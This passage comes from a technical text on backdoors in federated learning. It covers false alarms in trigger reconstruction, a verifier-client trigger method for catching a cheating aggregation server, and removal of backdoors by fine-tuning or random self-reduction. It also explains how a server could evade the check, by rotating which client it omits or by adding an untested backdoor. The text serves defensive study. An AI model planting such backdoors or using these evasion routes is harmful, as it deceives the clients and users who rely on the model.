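The usual cut-off is about two standard deviations below the median size. If the sizes of patterns for classes without a backdoor followed a normal distribution, each such class would have a 2.3% chance of a false alarm. A clean model with ten classes would then raise at least one false alarm about 21% of the time, and a clean model with 100 classes would do so about 90% of the time. A lower cut-off would reduce false alarms but miss more backdoors.

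The search also assumes a small trigger that works on every image. It does not suit triggers such as a striped background, or language models, which have no short list of possible targets. It failed to reconstruct the watermarks of Tekgul and colleagues. No efficient search can find an undetectable backdoor. A client that reconstructs a plausible trigger has reason to investigate, but a failed search is not evidence that the model is clean.

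### Planting a trigger to check the server

In the method of Qin and colleagues, a client already knows the trigger because it planted it. Before training, each of the $n$ clients receives a secret number between 0 and $n-1$, all of them different, so that exactly one client is the verifier in each round. A round with a verifier works as follows:

1. The verifier chooses a 2 × 2 patch of pixels with a secret position and colour, adds it to some of its images, and labels them with a secret target class.
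2. It computes its ordinary update, then the additional change that would teach the model its trigger. It multiplies this change by 10, so that averaging does not dilute it too much, and adds it to the update.
3. When the new model arrives, the verifier tests it on the marked images. If the model assigns at least 70% of them to the target class, the verifier accepts the round.

With honest aggregation, the trigger's success rate stayed above 70%. When the server left out the verifier's update, it fell to about 10% on CIFAR-10, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. Later training quickly erases each trigger, and the clients fine-tune the final model to remove what is left. The check took 0.39 seconds per round for ResNet-20 and 1.03 seconds for ResNet-18, about 100 and 1,900 times faster than LightVeriFL, respectively, and added no traffic.

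Suppose the server omits a share $\rho$ of the clients in a round. It doesn't know who the verifier is, so it omits the verifier with probability $\rho$ and escapes detection with probability $1-\rho$. If $k$ rounds are affected and the draws are independent, the server escapes in all of them with probability $(1-\rho)^k$. Therefore

$$P(\text{detection}) = 1 - (1-\rho)^k$$

If the server omits one of ten hospitals in each round, the clients detect it with 65% probability within ten rounds, 99% within 44 rounds, and more than 99.99% within 100.

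The draws are not independent, however, because the schedule repeats every $n$ rounds. This helps the clients if the server always omits the same hospital, since that hospital becomes the verifier within ten rounds and is certain to notice. But the server can omit a different hospital in each of the first ten rounds, with about a 37% chance of going undetected. If it succeeds, it can repeat the same sequence for the rest of the training, because the same hospitals will verify in the same order. The overall probability of detection therefore stays at about 63%, however many rounds follow. The clients can fix this by drawing a new secret schedule every ten rounds. They also need to report the results anonymously, or the server will learn the schedule from the reports.

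A more basic limit is that the method tests only whether the verifier's update is present. Suppose the server averages all the updates correctly and then adds a change $b$ that contains its own backdoor. The clients receive

$$w_{t+1} = \underbrace{w_t + \text{average of ordinary updates}}_{\text{honest result}} + \underbrace{\text{verifier's trigger}}_{\text{tested}} + \underbrace{b}_{\text{not tested}}$$

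If $b$ leaves the verifier's trigger intact, the model passes. A narrow change such as the one in DABS might well leave it intact, and then the probability of detection does not grow with the number of rounds the way it does for omitted updates. Qin and colleagues tested only omitted updates, not a server that adds a backdoor. A homomorphic hash takes far longer to compute but would detect any $b$.

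The method also conflicts with the defences against malicious clients. The verifier submits an update that contains a backdoor and is multiplied to survive averaging, which a filter should reject. Clipping would weaken the signal the verifier looks for. If the clients exempted verifiers from the filter, accomplices could claim the exemption too.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Clients can skip detection and assume every model has a backdoor. The simplest response is to fine-tune the released model on clean data, as Qin and colleagues do to remove their own triggers. Each client does this on its own computer, so the server cannot interfere.

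Fine-tuning removes some backdoors much better than others. It largely removed the advertising backdoor of Zhu, Dai and colleagues but hardly weakened the watermark of Tekgul and colleagues, which the server had renewed in every round. A backdoor that a malicious server renews in the same way may be similarly persistent. Without the trigger, the client can't tell whether fine-tuning would remove a backdoor or leave it largely intact. Fine-tuning on one hospital's scans may also make the model less accurate for other hospitals' patients.

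For some simple functions, backdoor removal can come with a guarantee. Suppose a model should compute $f(x) = 3x_1 + 5x_2$ modulo 101, but has a backdoor that makes its output wrong whenever $x_1 = 7$. To evaluate the input (7, 2), a client picks a random vector, say (60, 13), and queries the model on that vector and on the difference between the input and the vector, which is (48, 90) modulo 101. The outputs, 43 and 89, add up to 132, or 31 modulo 101, which is the correct value of $f(7, 2)$.

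This works because $f(x) = f(r) + f(x - r)$ for every $r$. The two queries, $r$ and $x - r$, are each uniformly random on their own, so the attacker's trigger almost never appears in either. If the model is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs, the result is wrong with probability at most $2\varepsilon$. The client can reduce this probability further by repeating the calculation with new random vectors and taking the most common answer, without having to find out whether the model has a backdoor.

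Medical scans have no such equation. A random array of pixels is not a scan, and a model's answers for two such arrays do not reveal the diagnosis for a third. For ordinary neural networks, the closest substitute is the vote among separately trained models. It also gives the right answer without identifying the attacker, but only if few enough clients are malicious.
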